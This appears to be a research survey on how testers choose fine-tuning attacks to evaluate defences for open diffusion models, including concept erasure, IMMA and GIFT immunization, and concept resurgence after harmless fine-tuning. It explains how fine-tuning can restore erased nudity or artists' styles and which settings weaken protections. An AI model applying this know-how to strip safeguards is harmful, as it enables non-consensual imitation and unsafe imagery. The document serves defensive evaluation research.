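# Choosing fine-tuning data and settings to test defences for diffusion models

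## Fine-tuning attacks on diffusion models and the defences tested against them

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Some developers publish their models' weights, which are the numbers set by training. Stable Diffusion is the best-known family of these open models. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own pictures. People do this to make pictures of their own dog or pictures in a favourite drawing style, but they can also use it to imitate a living painter without permission or to bring back sexual content that the publisher tried to keep out.

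Licences and safety filters do little to stop fine-tuning attacks. Zheng and Yeh (2023) point out in *IMMA* that a user can ignore an open model's licence and remove its safety filter. Researchers have therefore tried to build protection into the model's weights or into the pictures that an attacker would train on. To test such a defence, a tester has to attack it, and must choose the training pictures, the fine-tuning method and the settings. A defence can look strong under one choice and nearly useless under another, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which attacks the tester ran.

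### How a diffusion model learns, and how fine-tuning changes it

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, described the design behind Stable Diffusion. A separate network first compresses each training picture into a smaller array of numbers, the latent *z*, because working on full-size pictures costs far more computing. One training step then goes as follows:

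1. The training program draws a random time step *t* and adds a matching amount of random noise *ε* to the latent, which gives the noisy latent *z_t*.
2. The diffusion network receives *z_t*, *t* and an encoded version *τ(y)* of the picture's caption *y*, and outputs a guess at the noise.
3. The program compares the guess with the real noise and adjusts the weights *θ* to shrink the squared difference.

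Averaged over pictures, captions, time steps and noise, this is the noise-prediction loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The caption enters the network through cross-attention layers, which mix the encoded text into the image features. Several of the defences below alter only those layers.

Fine-tuning usually keeps this loss and changes the data. The network can already produce edges, faces, brushwork and lighting, so a small set of pictures only has to change what it produces for some prompts. Zheng and Yeh took versions of Stable Diffusion from which other researchers' software had removed one of ten object classes, and fine-tuned each version on 20 pictures of the missing object. On average, an image classifier recognised the object in 1.3% of the generated pictures before fine-tuning and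 in 45.5% after three passes through the 20 pictures.

Scores for individual objects varied widely around the average. The score for parachutes rose from 2.0% to 91.0%, while the score for cassette players rose only from 0.2% to 2.0%. The cassette player result is hard to interpret without the original model's score, since that model may never have drawn them well. Still, testing only cassette players would have given a very different picture of how easily erased objects return.

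### Four fine-tuning methods

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. It gives the attacker the most freedom but needs the most memory, because the optimizer stores data for every weight and each run produces a full-size copy of the model.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, needs far fewer resources than full fine-tuning. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for language models. It freezes each original weight matrix *W₀* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the layer uses *W₀ + BA*. If *W₀* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*, where *r* is the rank. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, LoRA trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million. *B* starts at zero, so training begins with the model exactly as its publisher released it. Hu and colleagues note that LoRA approaches full fine-tuning as the rank rises and it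 covers more layers. Two attacks described as LoRA can therefore differ considerably if they use different ranks.

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) teaches a model one particular subject from three to five photographs, each captioned with a rare word plus the name of the category, such as "a [rare word] dog". Training on so few pictures slowly erodes the model's ability to draw other dogs and makes its pictures of the subject monotonous. To counter both effects, Ruiz and colleagues had the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs and added a second noise-prediction term to the training loss for those pictures. On Stable Diffusion, the whole procedure took about 1,000 steps at a learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) of 5 × 10⁻⁶, or around five minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

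Textual inversion leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) invented a new word and trained only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word at the input to the text encoder. They used three to five pictures, the same noise-prediction loss and 5,000 steps. Textual inversion is an informative test of a model that has supposedly lost a concept because, if the concept comes back, the existing weights must still be able to produce it.

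Two papers can both report a "DreamBooth attack" but have trained different parts of the network. Ruiz and colleagues got their best likenesses with DreamBooth by training all layers. Zheng and Yeh describe DreamBooth as tuning a subset of the weights, such as the cross-attention layers, and also run a variant that combines it with LoRA.

### Three kinds of defence

Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it no longer generates a chosen concept. Many papers call it unlearning. A common reference point is Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. *CRCE* (2025) describes it as a form of self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the original model guides a second copy that does the learning. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) sets out the steps. The frozen copy predicts the noise twice, once with the concept in the prompt and once with no prompt. The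 difference between the two predictions is the push that the prompt gives to the picture. The second copy then learns to predict

$$\epsilon_{\text{no prompt}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{concept}} - \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}})$$

when it receives the concept, where *η* sets the strength. In other words, a prompt for the concept now steers the picture away from it. ESD needs only a text description of the concept and no pictures. One version, ESD-x, trains the cross-attention layers and suits artists' styles. The other, ESD-u, trains the remaining layers and aims at things like nudity that can turn up without anyone naming them.

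There are many alternatives to ESD. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) compares it with, among others, a method that computes new cross-attention weights by formula and one that first trains the model towards the concept and then moves the weights the opposite way. *TEA* (2026) adds a group of methods that steer the model during generation without changing its weights. These methods have a weakness against fine-tuning attacks, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the steering.

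According to *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), ESD's recipe also does not fit Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a different noise schedule known as flow matching. *FlowErase-RL* is one attempt to rework erasure for such models. Much of the evidence on fine-tuning attacks comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and may not apply to newer designs.

Immunization also changes the weights before release, but it aims to resist later fine-tuning. During the defender's training, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the current weights to learn the forbidden concept, lowering the noise-prediction loss on it. The defender then adjusts the starting weights to maximize the loss *after* this fine-tuning. The two steps alternate until the simulated attacker makes little progress. Papers call this a min-max problem. Zheng and Yeh also tried raising the loss without a simulated attacker. This ruined the model, which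 produced poor images when they later fine-tuned it on an unrelated object.

In practice, publishers would often use erasure and immunization together. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, observe that immunization usually starts from a model that has already gone through erasure. To see what immunization adds, they keep the erased model fixed and vary only the immunization applied to it.

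The third kind of defence protects pictures with faint noise, computed so that a model trained on them learns badly. An artist, or a private person worried about fake images, adds the noise before posting the pictures. *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023) does this for photographs of people. Zheng and Yeh object that such methods put the work on the people who need protecting, whereas immunization puts it on the publisher of the model. A difference that matters more for testing is that the person who posts the picture controls neither the attacker's model nor the rest of the attacker's collection. In *Anti-DreamBooth*'s own test with four training photographs, the protection still worked when two of them lacked the noise, but weakened when more did.

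| Defence | What the defender changes | Who then fine-tunes what | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure | The publisher alters the weights before release | An attacker or an ordinary user fine-tunes the erased model | Prompts for the concept produce it again |
| Immunization | The publisher alters the weights so as to obstruct later fine-tuning | An attacker fine-tunes the immunized model on pictures of the concept | The attacker does about as well as on an unprotected model |
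| Protective changes to images | An artist or private person alters pictures before posting them | An attacker fine-tunes a model of their choice on the altered pictures | The model reproduces the style or the person anyway |

The natural comparison for judging whether an attack has failed is the undefended baseline, which is the same model without the defence under test, fine-tuned in exactly the same way. If an attack gives poor pictures on both models, the attack was weak and the result is not evidence that the defence works. Studies of immunization often express the gap between the two models as a similarity gap ratio, which is the percentage by which the defence lowers the attacker's result. Studies of unsafe content tend to report an inappropriate rate instead, which is the share of pictures that a detector flags when the model is given a fixed list of prompts.

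### What makes up one attack

An attack configuration is one complete fine-tuning attack. It has four parts, (*D*, *M*, *h*, *θ₀*):

- *D* is the data, both pictures and captions, with any editing the attacker does to them.
- *M* is the fine-tuning method, including which layers it trains.
- *h* stands for the hyperparameters, the settings a person picks before training starts: learning rate, number of steps, optimizer, LoRA rank and so on.
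- *θ₀* is the set of weights from which training starts.

The DreamBooth recipe above fits this pattern, and changing any one part of it would make it a different attack. It trains all layers on a few captioned photographs, with the extra term for ordinary dogs, for 1,000 steps at the stated learning rate, starting from the published weights of Stable Diffusion.

Papers divide the description of a fine-tuning attack slightly differently. Li and colleagues (2026) specify an attacker by harmful data, adaptation strategy (which covers both method and hyperparameters) and initialization. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a defence called ResAlign, writes the fine-tuned model as a function of starting weights, dataset and configuration. The starting weights are worth listing because an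 attacker can alter the released weights before training begins, which Li and colleagues (2026) treat as a separate thing to test.

### Simulated attacker, attack set and attack space

Three different things tend to go by the name of "the attack" in this literature.

The simulated attacker is the fine-tuning process that the defender runs *while building* the defence. It serves as the attacker in the min-max problem and must take little compute because it runs many times. It can use a single configuration or one drawn at random from several.

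The attack set is the finite list of configurations that somebody runs to *evaluate* the finished defence.

The attack space is everything an attacker with a given budget could do. For someone with one graphics card and a free weekend, it includes every set of images they could gather, every method in the public toolkits, and every workable learning rate and rank, which is more than anyone could run.

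In a made-up example, a defender immunizes a model against LoRA at rank 4 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. An evaluator then attacks it with LoRA at two learning rates and with DreamBooth, each on two collections of paintings. The simulated attacker is one configuration, and the attack set contains six. The claim that the model resists fine-tuning is about the whole attack space, so the six runs support it only as far as they resemble the other attacks in that space. Any difference between the simulated attacker and the attacker the model later faces is attacker mismatch, which Li and colleagues (2026) call "attacker misalignment".

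The worst confusion is to use the simulated attacker as the attack set, which is much like scoring a classifier on its own training data. A high score there is poor evidence about new pictures, because the developer adjusted the classifier until it labelled the training pictures correctly. In immunization, the defender similarly adjusts the model's weights until a simulated fine-tuning run fails. Repeating that run after release confirms that the optimization worked, but doesn't show whether the defence holds at a larger learning rate or with other pictures.

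Li and colleagues (2026) offer a plausible explanation for this kind of overfitting. A larger learning rate may move the model out of the region around the released weights where immunization suppresses learning. They tested four immunization methods and found that changing the data, the settings or the starting weights substantially weakened the protection. In the ResAlign paper, Li and colleagues (2025) also expect that a defence trained against one fixed configuration may overfit to it, so they vary the simulated attacker during training.

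Earlier evaluations did hold out some images and attack methods. Zheng and Yeh attacked their immunized models with pictures that the defence had not seen. They also immunized models against DreamBooth and attacked them with textual inversion, and the reverse, and the protection carried over in the sample images they show. A defence can generalize beyond its simulated attacker, but measuring how far requires tests that are not close to that attacker.

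If anything, the comparison with classifiers is too favourable to the defences. Test images for a classifier are not normally chosen to make it fail, whereas an attacker can try several fine-tuning configurations after the model is released and keep whichever works. A defence that survives a random sample of unfamiliar configurations may therefore still fail against one that an attacker searched for.

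### Deliberate attackers and ordinary users

Erasure alone seems to offer little protection against a deliberate attacker who has pictures of the erased concept. Li and colleagues (2025) cite earlier studies in which as few as 20 training steps on harmful pictures largely restored a model's unsafe output. They doubt that any defence can hold out completely, because the attacker can treat the erased concept as a new one, and diffusion models are good at learning new concepts from a few pictures. If they are right, which seems hard to dispute for an attacker with enough data, the realistic aim is to make the attack harder. Test results should therefore include how many pictures, how much computing and how many failed attempts the attack took.

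An ordinary user with no interest in the withheld concept may undo the defence by accident. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned erased versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v2.1 on seemingly unrelated pictures and found that erased concepts came back, which they called "concept resurgence". Li and colleagues (2025) found the same with sexual content. Their detector flagged 6.8% of the pictures from a model treated with ESD. This rose to 22.1% after fine-tuning on a harmless selection from DiffusionDB, a public image collection, compared with 36.0% for the original model without erasure.

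The two can overlap, because a hobbyist who scrapes a few thousand pictures from the web may include some unsafe ones without noticing. Li and colleagues (2025) mixed unsafe pictures into harmless training sets. Once a fifth of the data was unsafe, models treated with most of the erasure methods they compared produced unsafe pictures nearly as often as the original model.

A realistic test needs both an attacker and an ordinary user who fine-tunes the model for harmless purposes. A publisher could stop every attacker by releasing a model that nobody can fine-tune, but would lose most of the point of releasing it. Li and colleagues (2026) therefore require an immunized model to do its original job, resist harmful fine-tuning, and remain easy to fine-tune for unrelated purposes. Testing the last requirement takes harmless fine-tuning runs.

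Deliberate attackers and ordinary users also call for different summaries of the same results. A deliberate attacker needs only one configuration that works, so the strongest attack in the set matters most. The risk for ordinary users depends on how often common configurations bring the concept back. If one configuration in fifty breaks a defence, the defence fails against an attacker who can find that configuration, while ordinary users face a risk of about 2%, assuming all fifty are equally popular.

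## IMMA and GIFT: defences tested close to the attack they were trained on

Zheng and Yeh released IMMA in 2023 and published it at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024. It brought immunization to text-to-image diffusion models, and developers of later methods still compare their results with it. In most of the original tests, the attack closely resembled the one used to train IMMA.

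### How IMMA trains against a simulated attacker

IMMA sets up the contest between simulated attacker and defender as one optimization problem inside another. The attacker's fine-tuning on a concept *c* is the inner problem, and the defender's response is the outer one. Zheng and Yeh write the two together as

$$\max_{\theta \in S}\; L(x_I, c;\, \theta, \phi^\star) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^\star = \arg\min_{\phi}\, L(x_A, c;\, \theta, \phi)$$

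Here *L* is the fine-tuning method's training loss, *θ* is the model's weights, and *S* is the part of them that the defender may change. *φ* is whatever the attacker trains, such as LoRA's added matrices or the embedding of a new word. The attacker looks for the *φ* that gives the lowest loss on one batch of pictures, *x_A*. The defender looks for a *θ* that keeps the loss high on another batch, *x_I*, even with the *φ* the attacker found.

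Since a complete fine-tuning run for every adjustment would be far too slow, IMMA gives the simulated attacker a single gradient step per round. A round goes as follows:

1. The program draws the two batches separately from one set of pictures of the concept.
2. It takes the attacker's parameters *φ* as the previous round left them and moves them one step towards a lower loss on *x_A*.
3. If the attacker trains weights that belong to the model itself, as DreamBooth does, the program copies the changed weights into the model.
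4. It moves the model's cross-attention layers one step towards a *higher* loss on *x_I*.

Against LoRA, Zheng and Yeh trained the defence for 1,000 steps with one picture per batch, which took six minutes on one data-centre graphics card. The method's second and third steps were essential. When they restarted the attacker from scratch in every round, or skipped the copying, a later DreamBooth run still learned the concept.

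Because of the single-step shortcut, the simulated attacker differs from a real one even if both use the same method and pictures. In training, the defender responds to every step the simulated attacker takes, whereas a real attacker starts from the finished weights and can take hundreds of steps with no response. Testing the defence against an attack with the simulated attacker's settings is therefore still informative, although it is probably one of the easier tests to pass.

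### The original attack set

Zheng and Yeh attacked three groups of concepts. The first consisted of eight artists' styles and ten kinds of object that ESD had erased from Stable Diffusion v1.4. For each style or object, they used the original model to generate 20 pictures for immunization and 20 others for the attack, then fine-tuned with LoRA for 20 passes through the attack pictures.

The second was nudity. They ran a public list of unsafe prompts through the original model and picked out 351 pictures in which a detector found nudity. They used 50 for the attack, another 50 for immunization, and the prompts of the remaining 251 for scoring.

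The third consisted of ten personal concepts, such as a particular purse or chair, each with four to six real photographs. They attacked these with textual inversion, DreamBooth, and DreamBooth with LoRA.

| Part of the attack | During immunization | During the attack | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of styles and objects | 20 pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 20 other pictures from the same model | New pictures, same source |
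| Pictures of nudity | 50 pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 50 other pictures from the same model | New pictures, same source |
| Personal concepts | A few photographs and a rare word | A different rare word; the setup mentions no separate photographs | New word |
| Fine-tuning method | One of the methods above | The same method for the main scores; a different one in some sample pictures | Mostly the same |
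| Length | One gradient step per round | 20 passes for LoRA | Different |
| Learning rate and other settings | One fixed set per method | One fixed set per method for all concepts | Not varied |
| Starting weights | The model under training | The immunized weights exactly as released | Not altered by the attacker |

Zheng and Yeh give the learning rate in the instructions that accompany their code, not in their paper. Li and colleagues (2026) later varied the rate for attacks on immunized diffusion models, starting from 10⁻⁴.

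Under these conditions, IMMA worked very well on the erased objects. After three passes of LoRA, the average recognition rate was only 2.2% on the immunized models, against 45.5% with erasure alone. The effect on nudity was smaller. After the attack, the model without immunization produced 60% less detected nudity than the original Stable Diffusion, and the immunized model produced 80% less. IMMA therefore halved the amount of nudity after the attack, but the attack alone had restored it to only about two fifths of the original level, so a stronger attack would have tested the defence harder.

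The biggest departure from the simulated attacker was the swap between DreamBooth and textual inversion. Protection carried over in both directions, which is more impressive than success against new pictures because only one of the two methods alters the network. However, Zheng and Yeh give no scores for the swap, so it is hard to know how much it weakened the protection.

Zheng and Yeh tested IMMA against an attacker who trained on JPEG pictures. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can destroy the faint noise that image protection relies on. IMMA still worked, but Zheng and Yeh had included JPEG pictures in the immunization data. The test therefore shows that a defender can prepare for compression, but not that IMMA copes with an edit nobody anticipated.

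### How to read a similarity gap ratio

To put a number on protection, Zheng and Yeh introduced the similarity gap ratio (SGR). Let *s*₀ be the similarity between reference pictures of the concept and the output of the attacked undefended baseline. Let *s*₁ be the same similarity for the attacked immunized model. Then

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{s_0 - s_1}{s_0} \times 100\%$$

If the baseline reaches a similarity of 0.60 and the immunized model 0.48, the SGR is (0.60 − 0.48) / 0.60, or 20%. An SGR of zero means immunization made no difference, and a negative value means the attack came closer to the reference pictures on the immunized model than on the baseline.

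A negative SGR could mean that immunization made the concept easier to learn, or that the attack never worked. Zheng and Yeh got negative scores for two of their ten personal concepts under DreamBooth, −14.7% for a chair and −7.4% for a lighthouse. When they looked at the pictures, they found that DreamBooth had failed to learn either one even without IMMA, so each score compared one failed attempt with another. Leaving both out raises DreamBooth's average SGR from 12.0% to 17.7%, a large change that has nothing to do with the defence. Similar failures with small positive scores would be much harder to spot.

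The ratio also doesn't show how high either result is, so readers need *s*₀ and *s*₁ as well. Falls from 0.10 to 0.08 and from 0.90 to 0.72 are both 20%, but in the first case the imitation was already too poor to need a defence, and in the second it may still be usable.

It also matters how the tester measures similarity. Zheng and Yeh used three measures: LPIPS, which compares pictures in a way designed to match human perception, and two that compare the features that the neural networks CLIP and DINO extract from them. Since LPIPS measures distance, they subtracted it from one. Their results for four of the ten erased objects show how loosely SGR follows a more direct measure, the share of pictures in which a classifier finds the object:

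| Object | Recognised after the attack, without IMMA | Recognised after the attack, with IMMA | SGR with CLIP | SGR with DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 91.0% | 0.0% | 19.3% | 68.6% |
| French horn | 80.2% | 0.4% | 8.1% | 30.3% |
| Church | 73.4% | 11.8% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Cassette player | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.7% | 12.2% |

The French horn almost disappeared, yet its SGR with CLIP is only 8%. With DINO, the church and the cassette player have similar scores, although the attack brought back the church but not the cassette player. Some of the disagreement between SGR and the recognition rates may come from scoring at different points in the fine-tuning, since the recognition rates were measured after three passes.

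Another likely reason is that unrelated pictures do not have a similarity of zero. Suppose they typically score 0.45. In the example above, only 0.15 of the baseline's 0.60 is then real resemblance, and the fall to 0.48 removes four fifths of it, though the SGR is still 20%. It is therefore risky to compare SGRs across concepts or similarity measures, and much safer to compare two defences with the same concept, measure and attack.

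Zheng and Yeh also asked 30 people which of two pictures, one from the attacked model with IMMA and one from the attacked model without it, better matched the reference pictures. All 30 chose the one from the model without IMMA. This confirms that people can see the difference, but a respondent could prefer one picture and still find the other a good enough copy.

### GIFT's different route

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, argue that IMMA protects too aggressively and harms the model's ability to draw and learn harmless things. Their method, also called GIFT, keeps the two-level structure but changes the inner level. Where IMMA simulates an attacker, GIFT trains the model on *safe* pictures with the ordinary noise-prediction loss so that it stays useful. The outer level then adjusts the cross-attention layers to minimize

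$$L_{\text{immunize}} = -L_{\text{unsafe}} + \beta \sum_{j} \text{MSE}(z_j, \epsilon_j)$$

The first term is loss maximization. *L*_unsafe is the noise-prediction loss on pictures of the unwanted concept, and the minus sign makes training increase it. Zheng and Yeh had found that maximizing this loss alone ruins a model, which is one reason GIFT also trains on safe pictures.

The second term is representation noising, which Abdalla and colleagues adapted from work on language models. As the network processes an unsafe picture and its caption, each layer *j* produces an array of intermediate values, *z_j*. The method draws random noise *ε_j* with the same mean and variance as *z_j* and trains the network to reduce the mean squared error (MSE) between the two. The weight *β* sets the strength of this term.

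The case for representation noising rests on a result from information theory. A network's output can carry no more information about its input than the intermediate values used to compute it, but the inner layers can still carry plenty of information about a concept when the output is useless. Loss maximization might therefore spoil the images while leaving most of what an attacker needs to restore them, so representation noising targets the inner layers directly.

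Abdalla and colleagues also claim that alternating the two kinds of step helps preserve the model's other abilities. The immunizing step starts from weights that the safe step has just changed. A Taylor expansion of the combined update therefore gives the two ordinary steps plus a correction, which depends on how the safe step alters the slope of the immunization loss. They attribute the benefit to this correction. The expansion does not show that the correction is large, and it may be very small because it contains the product of two learning rates. Plain training on safe pictures could explain most of the benefit.

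GIFT's training doesn't simulate an attacker, so GIFT can't overfit to a simulated learning rate or fine-tuning method. It can still overfit to the unsafe pictures in its training data, or to the way the released weights represent them.

### GIFT's attack set

Abdalla and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and kept the immunization and attack pictures separate. They attacked with DreamBooth on 26 personal objects. Each object had more than eight photographs, which they split into two sets. For each of ten artists' styles, they generated 40 pictures and split them equally. For sexual content, they split 40 pictures from a public dataset. They compared GIFT with IMMA in all three tests, with an undefended model on objects, and with ESD on styles and sexual content.

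On the objects, GIFT limited the attack about as well as IMMA by CLIP similarity. By LPIPS, it scored between IMMA and the undefended model. GIFT did better than IMMA on harmless objects, where its pictures scored close to the undefended model's and IMMA's scored much lower.

In the style test, Abdalla and colleagues trained on Van Gogh imitations and then prompted for a painting of a cat in his style. This distinguishes learning from copying well, because a model that has only memorised the training pictures can't produce such a painting. The ESD model could produce the style by step 100, while the IMMA model produced pure noise throughout. GIFT blocked the style completely until around step 600. After that, the model began to produce pictures close to its training examples, but not the cat.

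GIFT looks like a complete block at 500 steps but only a partial one at 1,300, so the outcome depends on when the tester stops. The later copying may have occurred because GIFT damaged the model's general grasp of the style, as Abdalla and colleagues believe, or because the model overfitted to 20 pictures. The ESD model also overfitted in the same test, but only after it had learned the style. An attack with several hundred paintings would help distinguish between these explanations.

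Abdalla and colleagues also tested LoRA, training one adapter (the set of matrices LoRA adds) on an ESD model and another on a GIFT model, without changing the immunization procedure. The ESD model's adapter restored the erased concept, but the GIFT model's didn't. This is a weaker test of overfitting for GIFT than switching fine-tuning methods was for IMMA, because GIFT had never trained against DreamBooth. It does show that GIFT's protection extends beyond a single fine-tuning method, but one comparison can't show whether it also extends across LoRA's ranks and learning rates.

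### Pairing each attack with a harmless run

For sexual content, Abdalla and colleagues fine-tuned each defended model twice, once on a safe concept and once on an unsafe one, and examined the pictures after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. The two runs together separated defences that either run alone would have confused:

| Defence | Fine-tuning on the safe concept | Fine-tuning on the unsafe concept |
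|---|---|---|
| ESD | Works | Works, so the defence fails |
| IMMA | Gives degraded pictures | Blocked |
| IMMA and ESD together | Gives degraded pictures | Works, so the defence fails |
| GIFT | Works | Blocked |

With only the unsafe run, IMMA and GIFT would look equally good. With only the safe run, ESD and GIFT would.

Even a model with random weights would get an excellent SGR, so every attack needs a comparison run on a safe concept. The safe run should use the same method, settings and number of pictures as the attack, so that only the subject changes, and it needs its own undefended baseline. Each configuration therefore needs four runs: safe and unsafe, each with and without the defence. If the defence lowers similarity by 40% on the unsafe concept and 35% on the safe one, most of the apparent protection is general damage. If it lowers similarity by only 2% on the safe concept, the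 protection is specific to the unsafe one.

Zheng and Yeh did check for side effects, but their main measure for personal concepts can miss general damage. For each fine-tuning method, they computed how similar the outputs with and without IMMA were, first for other concepts (*m*_other) and then for the immunized one (*m*_target). They reported the relative similarity gap ratio:

$$\text{RSGR} = \frac{m_{\text{other}} - m_{\text{target}}}{m_{\text{other}}} \times 100\%$$

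The IMMA paper reports only positive scores and concludes that a model protected by IMMA can still learn other things. But a positive score only means that IMMA harmed the target more than the other concepts. If *m*_other is 0.50 and *m*_target is 0.25, the RSGR is 50%, which looks good even though the harmless pictures have also changed a great deal.

Zheng and Yeh's test on erased objects was more revealing. Before any attack, immunization cut the average recognition rate for the nine other objects from 70.6% to 49.3%, which they call a limitation. This fits the damage that Abdalla and colleagues later reported, although they ran IMMA as a rival to their own method and may have tuned it less carefully. Abdalla and colleagues also found that IMMA combined with ESD fails to block the unsafe concept, but in the original results IMMA protected ESD models well. The two evaluations used different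 model versions, pictures and attacks, so it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement.

The choice of safe concept also affects how hard the test is. In one published example, Abdalla and colleagues immunized a model against a tortoise plush toy and then taught it a bass guitar. This is an easy pairing for the defence because the two objects have little in common. Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT may do more harm when safe and unsafe concepts look alike. A harder test would use another plush toy as the safe concept or, if the unsafe concept is a painter's style, the work of a different painter from the same movement.

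Abdalla and colleagues trained the GIFT model for another 1,000 steps on a harmless prompt about a barn and mountains. As they expected, this improved safe pictures, but it also made the model more resistant to the unsafe fine-tuning, for reasons that remain unexplained. Suriyakumar and colleagues had found that harmless fine-tuning can bring erased concepts back, so its effect may well depend on the defence or the pictures.

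### How far these tests reach

The attacks in both evaluations are realistic in one respect, because Zheng and Yeh built them on the example scripts of Diffusers, a widely used software library for diffusion models. Many people who fine-tune a model start from the same scripts. An attacker could plausibly collect a few pictures and run a standard recipe, and the results are decent evidence that immunization hinders this kind of attack.

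There is less evidence about attacks that differ from the one used to train the defence. For styles, both evaluations took the immunization and attack pictures from the same image generator, usually with the same short prompt. A person imitating a living painter would more likely use scans or photographs of real paintings, with uneven lighting and varied captions. No attack used more than 50 pictures of the concept, though a prolific artist's website may hold hundreds. Neither evaluation altered the released weights before the attack.

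The chair and the lighthouse show the largest gap. DreamBooth failed on both with its fixed settings, and Zheng and Yeh recorded the scores without trying other settings, as a tester following a protocol would. A person who wanted pictures of that chair would have changed the learning rate and tried again. Li and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of change weakened IMMA.

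## Erased concepts that return after harmless fine-tuning

The attacks on IMMA and GIFT used pictures of the withheld concept. Concept erasure can also fail when the fine-tuning data contain no such pictures. How badly it fails depends partly on what the harmless pictures show, so two testers who fine-tune the same erased model on different harmless pictures can reach opposite verdicts.

### When "unrelated" pictures are close neighbours

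Suriyakumar and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on celebrities, a fictional character, everyday objects and unsafe content. After each erasure they fine-tuned the model on randomly chosen material from the same domain. For example, a model that had lost 100 celebrities trained on pictures of other celebrities. The table gives the share of test pictures that showed the erased content before and after this fine-tuning, for four of the methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4:

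| Erasure method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff, which trains by two-level optimization | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE, which combines a formula with LoRA training | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE, which computes new cross-attention weights by formula | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

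UCE's results hardly changed in any column after fine-tuning, but a small rise counts in a defence's favour only if the erasure worked to begin with. It had worked for celebrities and objects, but UCE had left most of the unsafe content in place, so there was little for fine-tuning to bring back.

When one film star has been erased from a model, pictures of other film stars are about as close to the erased concept as harmless data can get, because they show the same kind of subject in the same kind of photograph. Suriyakumar and colleagues nevertheless call these fine-tuning pictures "seemingly unrelated". Their experiments are strong evidence that fine-tuning on closely related pictures revives an erased concept, but much weaker evidence about the effect of landscapes or product photographs.

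In their tests, after they erased cars and several other objects from a model and then fine-tuned it, a prompt for an airplane could produce a car. This happened with ESD, MACE and UCE, each on at least one object task. Most evaluations would miss this failure because prompting only for the erased concept doesn't reveal it, so the test prompts should also cover related concepts that the model was supposed to keep.

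### Three harmless collections, from cartoon creatures to people

An early attempt to vary the subject matter came from Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*. They removed nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with ESD and with SDD, a related method that trains the model to treat a prompt for the concept like an empty prompt. They then fine-tuned on three sets of anime-style pictures:

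- Pokémon, which shows cartoon creatures and no people.
- Naruto, which shows human characters.
- A selection from Danbooru, an illustration site, from which they removed explicit pictures but kept some mildly suggestive ones.

The share of generated pictures with exposed body parts rose along this sequence. The table includes the original model as an undefended baseline. The erasure and the later fine-tuning both changed all the weights in the columns marked "full", and both used LoRA in the columns marked "LoRA".

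| Fine-tuning data | Original model | ESD, full | ESD, LoRA | SDD, full | SDD, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Pokémon | 47.0% | 17.8% | 12.0% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| Naruto | 53.0% | 24.3% | 14.0% | 21.8% | 27.5% |
| Danbooru | 52.5% | 40.0% | 25.3% | 37.8% | 38.5% |

Fine-tuning on Pokémon made even the original model produce less nudity, so the baseline matters. As a share of the baseline, the fully fine-tuned ESD model reached 38% with Pokémon, 46% with Naruto and 76% with Danbooru, which keeps the datasets in the same order. With LoRA, however, Pokémon and Naruto both come to about 26%, so the large increase with Danbooru is the reliable part of the finding.

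Kim and colleagues ranked the three collections by judgement, without measuring their distance from nudity. The collections also differ in other ways, such as who drew the pictures. Their own test on Van Gogh's style shows that such a ranking is specific to the erased concept. With LoRA, the erased style came back most after fine-tuning on Naruto and second most after Danbooru, as measured by CLIP similarity. A collection that is far from one erased concept may be close to another, so an order based on nudity need not hold for a painter's style.

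They also varied the number of Pokémon pictures from 5 to 848. Large sets produced more unsafe output in the long run. With small sets, unsafe output rose early and then fell as the model overfitted. As with GIFT, the result depends on when the tester stops, but here stopping late can hide the failure.

Kim and colleagues also tested FLUX.1 [dev], a newer model with openly available weights. When they asked it for signed portraits, only 3% of the pictures had a signature. After they fine-tuned it with LoRA for 2,000 steps on Pokémon pictures without signatures, 25% did. They take this as evidence that the developer had suppressed signatures and that fine-tuning undid the suppression. That is plausible, but it remains a guess because the developer has not published how it trained the model.

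Later work, including the DiffusionDB test in the ResAlign paper, has confirmed the central claim that harmless data can undo erasure. It also supports the claim that a little training can be enough. Suriyakumar and colleagues used only 20 steps on 250 samples to bring back celebrities that MACE had erased. The claim that closer data do more damage has had less direct testing.

### The revival point

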